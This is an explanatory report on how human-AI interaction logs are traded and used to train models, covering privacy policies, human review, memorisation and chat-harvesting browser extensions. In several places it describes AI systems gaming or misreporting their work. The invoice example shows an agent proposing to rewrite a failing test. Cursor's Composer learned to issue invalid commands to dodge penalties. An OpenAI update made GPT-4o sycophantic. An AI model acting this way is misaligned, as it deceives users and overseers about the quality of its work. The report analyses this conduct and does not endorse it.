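# Markets for human-AI interaction logs and their effects on model training

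## What interaction logs are and how they become training data

An interaction log is a stored record of the prompts, responses and any tool use in an exchange between a person and an AI system. Chatbots produce one with every conversation. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, produce longer logs known as agent traces, which some researchers call trajectories. Companies train new models on these logs. The logs also change hands, occasionally for money, more often for a discount or a free service, and sometimes without the user knowing.

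An invented coding session shows what an interaction log contains. A developer tells an agent that some customers' invoices come out a cent too high. The agent opens the file that adds up invoices, along with its tests, and writes in its reasoning that the code rounds every line before adding, which could explain the error. It moves the rounding to the end and runs the tests, but one fails. The agent proposes changing the figure that the test expects. The developer tells it to leave the test alone because the accountants want every line rounded, and to look at the discounts. The agent restores the rounding, finds that the code subtracts discounts after rounding instead of before, and fixes that, after which the tests pass.

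Perhaps two changed lines from all this end up in the finished program. The trace records the wrong guess, the failed test, the agent's readiness to alter a test it could not pass, and an accounting rule that may not be written down anywhere else. It also includes whatever the agent read along the way, so if the test file used real customers' names, the trace contains them too.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had opted in to logging. These traces include prompts, responses, file edits, shell commands and their output, counts of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and, for more than 6,600 sessions, the agent's visible reasoning. Only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' commits, and most of the rest exists only in the traces. *Agent Traces*, Hugging Face's guide for people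 who want to publish their sessions, lists screenshots, secrets, private code and personal data among the possible contents.

### Training on the responses

A base model is a model trained only to predict text, before any training to act as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce example responses. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rivals of abusing distillation but calls the method itself widely used and legitimate. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

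*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of output that a teacher model can supply, text and logits. Logits are the scores used to compute the probability of every possible next token. A log normally preserves only the text, so someone who trains on acquired logs can copy what the teacher wrote but cannot see how likely it was to write something else.

For each token of the recorded response in a log, supervised fine-tuning computes the probability that the student would have produced it, then adjusts the student to increase the logarithm of that probability. The user's messages and the tool results normally serve only as context. In the invoice session, the student would therefore learn to imitate the agent's words, not the developer's. If a model other than the student produced those words, fine-tuning on the log is distillation.

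A trainer can have the model imitate the user instead of the agent. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model to write the user's next message, given the user's overall goal and the conversation so far. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) also computes the training loss on the user's turns alone. The result is a simulated user.

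Ordinary fine-tuning on logs teaches a student the assistant's mistakes along with its good work. A student trained on the invoice session learns to propose rewriting the test as well as to fix the discount. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, found that simply cutting the bad parts did harm. The team trained on sessions between its company's own senior engineers and a coding assistant, after a second model had marked which stretches of the assistant's work the engineers disliked. With all stretches weighted equally, the student averaged 41.8% on three tests of repairing real software. Ignoring the disliked stretches lowered the average to 37.2%, while giving them 0.8 of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. The team's explanation is that failed work still contains a good deal of useful language and code. Halving the weight gave 35.1%, which is worse than ignoring the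 stretches, and this odd ordering is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

### Training on the user's reactions

When a user tells an agent to "leave the test alone", the user is judging its work, and a trainer can turn that judgment into a reward. Baumann and colleagues sort such pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure, and in sessions with the agent Claude Code they found it after roughly 46% of prompts. The Qwen Team found a lower rate. Across 125,528 sessions, excluding the opening requests, its judge model labelled 20.0% of rounds negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. The two groups of developers differ, and the Qwen judge was instructed to label ambiguous messages neutral, so the gap may owe as much to the labelling as to the users. Praise is also rare in chat. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified the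 user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. They counted 1.25% as positive feedback, compared with 26.5% in which the user tried again and indicated what had been wrong.

Of the several ways to use these reactions, the Qwen Team prefers one that compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its earlier self. Training makes the stretches of work that users approved of more likely than they were under the frozen copy, and the stretches they objected to less likely. Neutral stretches get ordinary fine-tuning. This method pushes the model away from mistakes, which reweighting cannot do. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, the model scored 59.8% with this method and 54.2% with plain fine-tuning. On an internal test, it scored 28.1% and 14.8% respectively.

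Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels. They cut each conversation into triples: the history x, the response y and the user's next message o. The student then scores every token of y twice, once in the ordinary way and once with o added to its prompt as a hint from the future. The training signal for a token is

log p(token | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(token | x, earlier tokens)

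Suppose a user asked for a yes or no, got a full sentence, and complained. The model might give a filler word in that sentence a probability of 0.20 without the complaint and 0.05 with it. The difference in natural logarithms is about −1.4, so training makes the word less likely. The same model serves as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees the complaint. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, whose answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more, from 37.9 to 46.1, but did worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

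Jin and colleagues took the separation further. They were training a Llama model and did not want to train on GPT outputs, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. Where a user had tried again with feedback, Llama used the feedback to revise its answer, and training favoured the revision over the original. However, a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not apply to Llama's. Llama saw the surrounding conversation when it wrote the new answers, which presumably reduces the mismatch.

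A provider that serves its own model has an advantage over anyone who acquires old logs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the code editor Cursor's developer turns users' reactions into rewards for its Composer model and can release an updated version every five hours. The model being trained is therefore the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the data. Logs from elsewhere lack this match, which the Cursor team says makes training harder and over-optimisation more likely. The WildChat results above suggest that such logs still have some value.

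Users' reactions can also mislead. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalized. Cursor responded by counting them as failures.

### Rebuilding the task

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and learns to favour what scored well. A log of a coding session can supply the task. The trainer restores the code to its state before the session, gives the original request to a new agent and checks the result, without using the old agent's steps. The *MiMo-V2.6* technical report (2026) describes a related practice in which the model's developer collects everyday development requests from its employees as a source of coding tasks.

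Few recorded sessions can be turned into usable tasks. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 11,260 sessions and ended with 109 usable tasks, or 0.97%. They were building a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing agents, and deliberately used strict filters, so a company seeking training material could accept more. But it would face the same obstacles: sessions without a recoverable copy of the code, without a clear goal, or whose main result depended on private credentials or a live service.

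The user's later messages also respond to the original agent's work, so they may not fit what a new agent does. "Leave the test alone" is irrelevant if the new agent never touched the test. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore models what the user wanted and when each demand arose, and a simulated user speaks up only if the new agent's work calls for it. Wu and colleagues use much the same approach.

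A rebuilt task thus takes its request, goals and corrections from the human, and little from the model. Some of the original agent's approach can still end up in the marking criteria, because Wu and colleagues may consult the code change from the original session when writing them, and their filters favour sessions in which the agent wrote most of that change.

### A person's data and a model's behaviour

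The invoice session contains a developer's words, an employer's code and perhaps some customers' names. It also contains a few hundred choices by one model, such as which file to open first, when to run the tests and what to do when one fails. Every log records both what people and companies supplied and how a model behaved, and most disputes over the trade in logs come from considering only one of the two.

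Interaction logs can contain personal information besides names and passwords. Over months, a user who never types their name may still tell a chatbot how they work and what worries them. Jin and colleagues wrote a short profile of each WildChat user's preferences from that user's history and used the profiles in training.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares 284 sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 by a smaller model trained on Claude's traces through supervised fine-tuning. The smaller model used all the same types of action as Claude but varied its choices among them less. It is less clear whether the imitation helped, because the smaller model's successful sessions shared 20.4% of Claude's tool-use patterns and its failed sessions shared nearly as many, 19.3%. A model trained on another model's outputs may also pick up behaviour that the buyer of the data never asked for,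 which is known as trait transfer. *Imprinting* (2026) tests for this using only correct answers to science and reasoning questions.

Redaction removes names, passwords and other sensitive details before a log is shared. It protects the person, but the model's habits still show in its answers. Regenerating the answers, as Jin and colleagues did, removes most traces of the original model but doesn't change what the person wrote. Consent also differs for each part of a log. The developer in the invoice session can agree to share what they typed but not the employer's code, and the provider's terms may restrict how anyone uses the model's answers.

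Interaction logs differ from older kinds of training data. People usually publish web text for others to read, and although much of it now comes from AI systems, it seldom includes the request, the failed attempts and the complaint that produced it. Hired annotators know that they are labelling data and are paid to do it, typically by ranking answers to isolated prompts. Jin and colleagues measured the variety of requests in WildChat at 0.865, where higher means more varied, against 0.751 and 0.848 for two annotated collections, a slim lead over the better of those. Real users have a stake in the answer, which annotators mostly lack, but few of them are thinking about training when they type. Messages between people raise privacy problems for both people, whereas a log has a model on one side, and the model's developer may object to others copying it.

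### Who holds a copy, and what they can trade

The provider of an AI system automatically gets a copy of users' interactions, and it usually offers the service in exchange for this data. On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from 24 April it would train on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of users on individual plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. Business plans were exempt. GitHub says that users who opt out keep all the features, so sharing data is hardly a condition of using the service, and GitHub relies on users leaving the default setting in place.

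Some providers offer free usage or discounts in exchange for interaction logs. OpenAI gives eligible organisations up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on smaller ones if they share their API traffic, according to *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. It does not train on API traffic by default. The organisation must confirm that it has permission to share the data, and it receives the tokens even though its customers may have written the prompts. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, gives users a 1% discount if they let it use their prompts and responses to improve its product. It says it has never sold or licensed prompt data.

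Users often hold copies as well, because several coding agents save each session on the user's machine. Users can sell these files or give them away, for instance by uploading them to Hugging Face. An employer may hold sessions from its whole staff. Alibaba's engineers and the MiMo employees supplied their own companies' training data, and GitHub had already trained on logs from employees of Microsoft, its parent. An employer can also sell such records to outsiders, as the Spirit Airlines case illustrates, which raises the question of price.

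A browser extension can secretly copy conversations as they pass through the browser. The security firm Koi reported this behaviour in a family of extensions with over 8 million users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* reports that the company behind the best known of them is affiliated with a data broker, and that Koi alleges the chats were sold for marketing analytics, which is a different use from training. Resellers, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, are unofficial services that forward users' requests to a commercial model. They can keep and sell everything that passes through them.

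A rival laboratory can also make its own logs by posing as a customer. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If so, those laboratories wanted the logs for the model's responses.

"Market" is a loose term here for documented sales, barter such as OpenAI's free tokens, and alleged trade that nobody has established. Each case below is labeled by type.

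## Chat providers that train on their own users' conversations

The largest exchange of interaction logs is between chat providers and their users. People get a chatbot, free or for a monthly fee, and the provider gets their conversations. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users. The provider sets the terms, which hardly any users negotiate, and users' only control is usually a setting that allows training by default.

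### What six companies' policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The companies spread the relevant facts across sub-policies and help pages, so the researchers had to review 28 documents, including six for OpenAI. They coded the passages by hand, under headings such as retention and third-party sharing, and a second team member checked each person's work. They didn't use language models for the coding because they didn't trust them to do it accurately.

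Their standard was the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires a company's privacy policy to describe its data practices comprehensively. The Act allows companies to collect personal data. Once a company has collected their data, Californians can find out what it holds, correct it, delete it, stop the company from selling or sharing it, and limit the use of sensitive details. The company may not treat them worse for using these rights.

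All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is a notice inside its Nova chatbot, since its written policies did not mention AI training. Meta offered no clear way to opt out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Business customers were mostly opted out of training by default.

Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. King and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because conversations include context that forms do not. A form might record that someone has HIV, while a chat might also record how they contracted it.

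The researchers found that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but the evidence for three of them is indirect. Google said it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because 13-year-olds could open accounts and the companies' policies made no exception for them. The paper's summary table, however, lists Amazon as not allowing such accounts. Microsoft excluded signed-in minors from training, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18, although it did not check ages at sign-up.

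The study shows what companies have reserved the right to do. When a company writes that it "may" train on chats, King and colleagues assume that it does unless the company rules this out. That is a fair way to judge what users have agreed to, but it doesn't establish whether the company trains on nearly all chats or a small sample.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to be the exception because it trained on a consumer's chats only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or if its safety systems had flagged the conversation. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, Anthropic announced that it would ask every consumer user to choose whether it could train on their chats. The choice covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions run from those accounts, and applied only to new or resumed conversations. Users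 who had not chosen by 8 October (originally 28 September) could not continue using Claude until they did.

Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), existing users saw a pop-up with the permission already switched on and had to uncheck it to refuse. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's documents still describe it both ways. Its main privacy policy allows training "unless you opt out", while its policy for non-users refers to chats that the user has "opted into" sharing.

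Anthropic would keep chats for five years if the user agreed to training and for 30 days if the user refused. A user who left the switch on was therefore also agreeing to much longer storage. Anthropic said it would filter or obscure sensitive data and would not sell users' data to third parties.

None of this applied to business, government and education plans, or to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The exemption depends on the type of account, whatever the conversation is about. The consumer terms therefore cover an engineer who runs Claude Code on a personal Max plan, even when the code belongs to an employer whose API account is exempt.

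### The terms at the end of 2026

The three largest chatbot developers with published opt-outs now have similar defaults but rather different exceptions. The comparison below uses Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, along with the companies' related policy pages.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
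| Trains on consumer chats | Unless the user opts out | Unless the user opts out | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Keeps them for | Up to 5 years, de-identified, for training; 30 days after an opt-out | As long as the user leaves them in the history | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off |
| Can still train on, after an opt-out | Feedback, and chats flagged for safety review | Feedback, and some security work | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of earlier chats |
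| After the user deletes a chat | Erases it within 30 days | Erases it within 30 days, unless already de-identified | Keeps chats that reviewers have seen for up to 3 years |

Users who have opted out of training can easily trigger the feedback exception by accident. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer may allow OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. OpenAI's security exception covers sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted users access for sensitive work. OpenAI says it uses those sessions to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

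Users who refuse can also lose features. With Keep Activity off, Gemini cannot connect to Google Workspace, and its Spark agent does not work at all. The exchange of data for features is more explicit here than at GitHub, where users who opt out keep every feature.

Gemini users can import their chat histories from rival chatbots, and Google treats the imported chats like any other Gemini activity, which includes training on them. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates Google's disclosure of this to 27 March 2026. A history imported from ChatGPT includes the answers of OpenAI's model, and Google does not specify whether it trains on those answers or only on what the user wrote. Training on the answers would be distillation of OpenAI's model.

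OpenAI's changes were smaller. Its March 2026 explanation of training listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as the individual services covered, while its current help page lists ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Codex has a separate setting that controls training on the user's wider coding environment, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change that setting.

Anthropic did not change its training default in 2026, but it did change its data retention rules and privacy policy. Since 9 June, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic says it does this to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. The new privacy policy took effect on 8 July. In ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts, the most consequential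 addition is a sentence that makes users responsible for having the rights and permissions to whatever they submit.

These settings matter more with agents, which gather material that the user never typed. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (January 2026), an essay, gives the example of a person who starts Claude Code in a documents folder to build a note-taking app, forgetting that one of the notes contains a medical record. The essay found no way for consumers to delete a single session from the servers of any major coding agent. They could delete the whole account, or opt out and wait for the retention period to end. The essay also suggests that cheap subscriptions may partly be payment for data. If so, the gap between subscription and API prices would roughly indicate what the sessions are worth. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, and providers have other reasons to subsidise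 subscriptions.

### The people who read the chats

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes along with whole conversations. Cox saw instruction guides, internal messages, the rating system and several of the prompts. Many users probably think that only software processes their conversations.

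A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT responses. The dashboard does not show a username, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used the chatbot for before and can include where they live. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT not to share their contents.

OpenAI replied that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. Contractors have instructions to escalate any personal information they find. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

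Providers formally disclose this practice, though users' consent does little more than satisfy the terms of service. OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists improving model performance among the reasons staff and outside contractors may read chats, unless the user has opted out. Google tells Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. But someone who works with the Lily prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations, and a user who asks the chatbot to keep a secret plainly hasn't understood that other people may read the chat.

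### Everyone else in the conversation

Suppose an employee of a small consultancy pastes a client's contract into a personal Claude or ChatGPT account and asks for a summary. The contract contains the client's prices, the names of two signatories and a mobile number. If the account's setting that allows training on conversations is on, the employee has in a sense agreed to share the conversation, but the employer, the client and the two signatories have not, and they may never learn that it was shared.

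Business exemptions do not apply, because the account is personal. Redaction could remove the names and the mobile number, but a summary of the deal would probably still contain the prices. Anthropic's July policy makes the employee responsible for having authority to submit the document. Google likewise tells users to upload only content that they have the rights and permissions to use. These clauses determine whom the provider can blame, but they do not give it the client's permission, and it has no practical way to check whether anyone obtained that permission.

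Anthropic's policy for non-users explains how signatories without an account can ask what data the company holds about them, object to its use or request deletion, depending on where they live. But a signatory would first have to suspect that a stranger's chat contained their name. The client company has less protection, because its prices are not personal data and so data protection law does not cover them. It would have to rely on its confidentiality agreement with the consultancy.

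When users write about a partner's illness, a colleague's behaviour or a friend's divorce, the person described has likewise not agreed to the conversation being used for training. Covert collection by browser extensions lacks even the user's knowing agreement, but no improvement to the chat provider's pop-up would obtain consent from the people described.

### What European and Californian law require

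Unlike the Californian Act, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground before it processes any personal data. For chatbots, the relevant grounds are usually consent, a contract with the user, or the company's "legitimate interests". A company can rely on legitimate interests only if the interest is genuine, the processing is necessary to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The regulation also limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose.

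Providers do not generally rely on consent to train on text chats, even in Europe. Google cites its contract with the user for answering questions and legitimate interests for improving its models. It relies on consent only for certain features, such as training on voice recordings. Anthropic also cites legitimate interests for training and consent for feedback, and in July 2026 it added scientific research. Wheeler notes that the interest Anthropic claimed in 2025 was ensuring that "artificial intelligence has a positive impact on society". Almost any training would seem to serve an interest that broad, so its legality depends mostly on whether the training is necessary and how the company's interest balances against users' interests and rights.

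King and colleagues do not attempt a full analysis under the GDPR, but compare the providers' position with that of Clearview AI, which European authorities stopped from building a business on people's faces without their consent. A chat provider has a better case than Clearview when it comes to its own users, because they typed the words into its service and can switch training off, but neither point applies to the people who signed the pasted contract.

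Chat providers also have to handle sensitive data, because people often discuss health, religion and sexual orientation with chatbots. The GDPR prohibits processing such information unless an additional condition holds, such as explicit consent, and a commercial company's legitimate interests are not among those conditions.

Under the GDPR, people can object when a company processes their data on the basis of legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Californian law has no general equivalent. Its right to stop the sale or sharing of data gives users little protection when a provider trains its own model on their chats, because the provider has not sold the data. The right to delete, which both legal systems include, is more useful, although it works well for stored logs but badly for trained models.

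### Why deletion does not reach the model

Anthropic tells users that a deleted chat will not be used in future training but remains part of training runs already under way and of models already trained. Engineers cannot look up and erase a particular conversation in a trained model, because each log slightly adjusts a very large number of the model's internal values, or weights, and other logs adjust the same ones.

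The nudges usually blend into general patterns, but sometimes the model memorises a passage and can reproduce it. A model that has learned nothing about the ten-digit mobile number in the contract might give each correct digit a probability of 0.1, so the chance of producing the whole number is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If memorisation raises the probability of each digit to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9^10, or about 35%. Someone who supplies the words that came before the number would then get it roughly once in every three attempts.

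The number can enter the model even if the provider trains it to imitate only the responses, because responses often repeat the user's details. A summary of a contract, for example, will repeat details from the contract. King and colleagues found no policy that explained which parts of a conversation the provider trains on.

Researchers have extracted training text from commercial models more than once. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output training data. They recovered over 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing its safeguards. They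 recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1.

Both teams recovered published text, and a famous novel appears many times in training data. A model is much less likely to memorize a phone number that occurs in one chat, and removing duplicates before training, as Anthropic says it does, makes this even less likely. The risk is greater for details that recur, such as an address in a CV that someone has pasted into forty conversations. To recover such details, an outsider would also need some idea of what to ask for.

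A regulator can order a company to delete the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission has required three companies to destroy the personal data they had misused and the algorithms they built with it. The agency had not done this to any large language model developer when King and colleagues wrote. Such an order seems unlikely if the model was very expensive to train and the complaint concerns one person's phone number.

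### When users reward flattery

Providers can reward a model based on users' thumbs-up clicks and typed reactions. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so rewarding a model for approval encourages flattery, which researchers call sycophancy.

Providers combine several rewards, and changing their weights can change which answer training favors, even if the users' tastes and the model stay the same. Suppose that a trainer's main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the reward from users' approval is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65.

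OpenAI described a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI did not blame the clicks alone, the episode is evidence that rewarding user approval can contribute to sycophancy, but it does not show how large the effect is.

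Before release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, although none specifically measured sycophancy, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. A flattering model will tend to score well in a trial that measures whether users like it, for the same reason that the training rewarded flattery.

Contractors on Project Lily now rate ChatGPT's answers, and their instructions include making it less sycophantic. Unlike the user, a contractor has no stake in hearing the user's business plan praised, but has to read the plan to rate the answer.

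## Browser extensions that copied and sold chatbot conversations

On 15 December 2025, Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension, had been copying its users' chatbot conversations since July. The extension offered a virtual private network (VPN), which many people install for privacy. A VPN sends a user's traffic through another company's server so that websites cannot see where it comes from.

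While searching for extensions able to read AI chats, the firm found Urban VPN Proxy, which had 6 million Chrome users and a "Featured" badge. Google awards the badge only after reviewing an extension. The firm had expected to find a few obscure extensions. Three more products from the same publisher contained identical code: a second VPN, an ad blocker and a security tool. The publisher offered all four for both Chrome and Microsoft Edge, for a total of eight extensions with slightly more than 8 million installs. Urban VPN Proxy accounted for over 90% of those installs.

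Antipov (2026) points out in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*, written for the Russian news site SecurityLab, that the number of installs is a poor measure of the number of victims. Some people who installed the extensions presumably never opened a chatbot, and the number of people affected is unknown.

### How the extension read the chats

Encryption protects a chat in transit between the browser and the provider's servers. But the browser has to decrypt the text to display it, and an extension with permission to read and change web pages can access the decrypted text.

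When a user opened one of the targeted chatbots, Urban VPN Proxy inserted a script written for that site. The script substituted its own versions of fetch() and XMLHttpRequest, which web pages use to send and receive data, so every prompt and response ran through the extension's code. The script picked out the conversation and passed it to a background process, which compressed it and sent it to Urban VPN's servers.

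Urban VPN's extension covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. It copied prompts and responses, along with timestamps, conversation identifiers, session details and the model's name. Urban VPN therefore had logs from eight competing services, labelled by model, whereas a chat provider normally sees only conversations with its own product.

The extension copied conversations even when the VPN was off, because it copied them from the web page. A VPN cannot read the encrypted chats it carries. The extension had no setting to stop the collection, so users had to disable or uninstall it.

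The copying began with version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so people who had installed a plain VPN years earlier received the new code without doing anything.

### What the company told users

Urban VPN disclosed the collection, but what users learned depended on how much of the company's statements they read. The table is based on Koi Security's comparison of those statements.

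| | When users would see it | On AI chats | On who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome store listing | Before installing | Advertises "AI protection", which checks prompts for personal data; the list of data handled has no entry for AI chats | No sale to third parties outside "approved use cases" |
| Consent prompt | During setup | Includes "ChatAI communication" in the data processed to protect the user | Refers users to the privacy policy |
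| Privacy policy | If they look it up | Prompts and outputs are part of the browsing data collected | Affiliated data broker and its business partners; prompts also disclosed for marketing analytics |

Someone who read only the listing would have concluded that the extension looked at chats to protect users. The AI protection feature did warn users who were about to give a chatbot their email address, but the extension collected chats separately and sent the same address to Urban VPN whether the feature was on or off.

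In *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025), Malwarebytes puts the case in a grey area, where a company technically discloses a practice that most people would never knowingly accept. That seems right for new users, who saw the words "ChatAI communication" in the updated prompt, although they could not use the VPN without accepting the rest. It is too generous for people who installed the extension before July, because they never saw that prompt. Their only notice was a privacy policy revised on 25 June, two weeks before the update. By contrast, Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up in August 2025, although its switch was already on.

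### From Urban VPN to BiScience

The extension's publisher, Urban Cyber Security, belongs to BiScience, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). BiScience is a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people. It had mainly dealt in clickstream data, or records of the pages people visit. Researchers had previously found that BiScience tied these records to persistent device identifiers and gave other developers a software kit for collecting more.

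Koi's analysis of the code shows the chats going to Urban VPN's servers. The evidence for what happened next is weaker, since it comes from Urban VPN's own privacy policy. The policy counts AI prompts and outputs as browsing data, and states that BiScience receives raw browsing data and turns it into "insights" for business partners. Urban VPN also wrote that it tries to filter personal details out of prompts but cannot guarantee to remove them all. An older Chrome Web Store listing for a sister product, *Urban Browser Guard*, had assured users that affiliates received browsing data only in "an aggregated, anonymized format".

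The last step, from BiScience to its customers, is the least clear. Koi states that the conversations were sold to advertisers, but it infers this from the policy and did not observe a sale. Antipov notes that the amount of data passed to third parties and the commercial terms are not public. It is also unclear whether customers could read the chats or saw only statistics drawn from them.

Google's rules for the Chrome store prohibit developers from selling user data to data brokers, except for data that an extension needs for its purpose. According to The Hacker News, an anonymous researcher claimed in January 2025 that BiScience and its partners exploited this exception by adding visible features that supposedly required browsing history. AI protection would fit this pattern, since it gave the extension a respectable reason to read chats, though it is only a guess that the company designed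 it for that reason.

### Removal, return and a lawsuit

Google did not immediately respond to The Hacker News, and Microsoft said it was investigating. All four products were gone from the Chrome store by 18 December 2025 and from the Edge store by 23 December. Koi researcher Idan Dardikman could not tell whether Google had removed the Chrome versions or the publisher had withdrawn them, but Google had removed their Featured badges the day before.

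Gray's *Urban VPN Review*, written for Gizmodo, reports that the main extension was back on Chrome by November 2026, with 7 million users. The company is more open in its current privacy policy, where it describes its parent as a data broker and lists chatbot prompts and replies among the data it shares with business customers, now in aggregated form. Gray tested the VPN's speed and security, but not whether the extension still copies chats.

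Under the company's terms, a promise not to collect data is a feature of the Premium plan, which costs between $4.95 and $12.99 a month. Free users therefore exchange their data for the service, much like OpenAI customers who share API traffic for free tokens, but they are far less aware of the exchange. The Premium price also covers extra security features, so it is a poor measure of what the data is worth.

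On 25 November 2026, almost a year after Koi's report, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported that attorneys were looking into possible claims by Californian users. On 3 December the federal court for the Northern District of California registered *Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security*, in which a Californian accuses the company of secretly intercepting confidential chats and profiting from them. The plaintiff also wants to sue on behalf of other users. Urban Cyber Security denies that it collected conversations covertly. Its defence will presumably centre on the consent prompt and the privacy policy, while the plaintiff's case will presumably centre on the automatic update.

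### Fake assistants

Other extensions stole conversations. Microsoft's security researchers investigated a group that posed as AI assistants and had about 900,000 installs. The people behind them had studied a genuine assistant extension, AITOPIA, and imitated its branding and permission requests. Microsoft found the extensions active in more than 20,000 organisations. In some cases, a browser with a built-in AI agent had downloaded one without the user's explicit approval.

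These extensions also asked users for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable data", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900k users*. They then sent chats and the addresses of open tabs to the attackers' servers about every 30 minutes. Users could refuse at first, but later updates turned the collection back on.

The fake assistants' consent request was false. Urban VPN's was incomplete, but its privacy policy broadly matched what the extension did, and users can sue the registered company behind it. Microsoft does not name the operators of the fake assistants, and their reason for wanting the chats is unknown.

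The technique is much the same in both cases, so stores find it hard to tell them apart from the code. PromptSnatcher, a set of ad blockers that Cyber Security News (2026) described in August, also replaced fetch() and XMLHttpRequest. The extensions did block adverts, using well-known public filter lists, and kept the copying code separate, so a casual inspection would have found nothing unusual.

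### A searchable database of private chats

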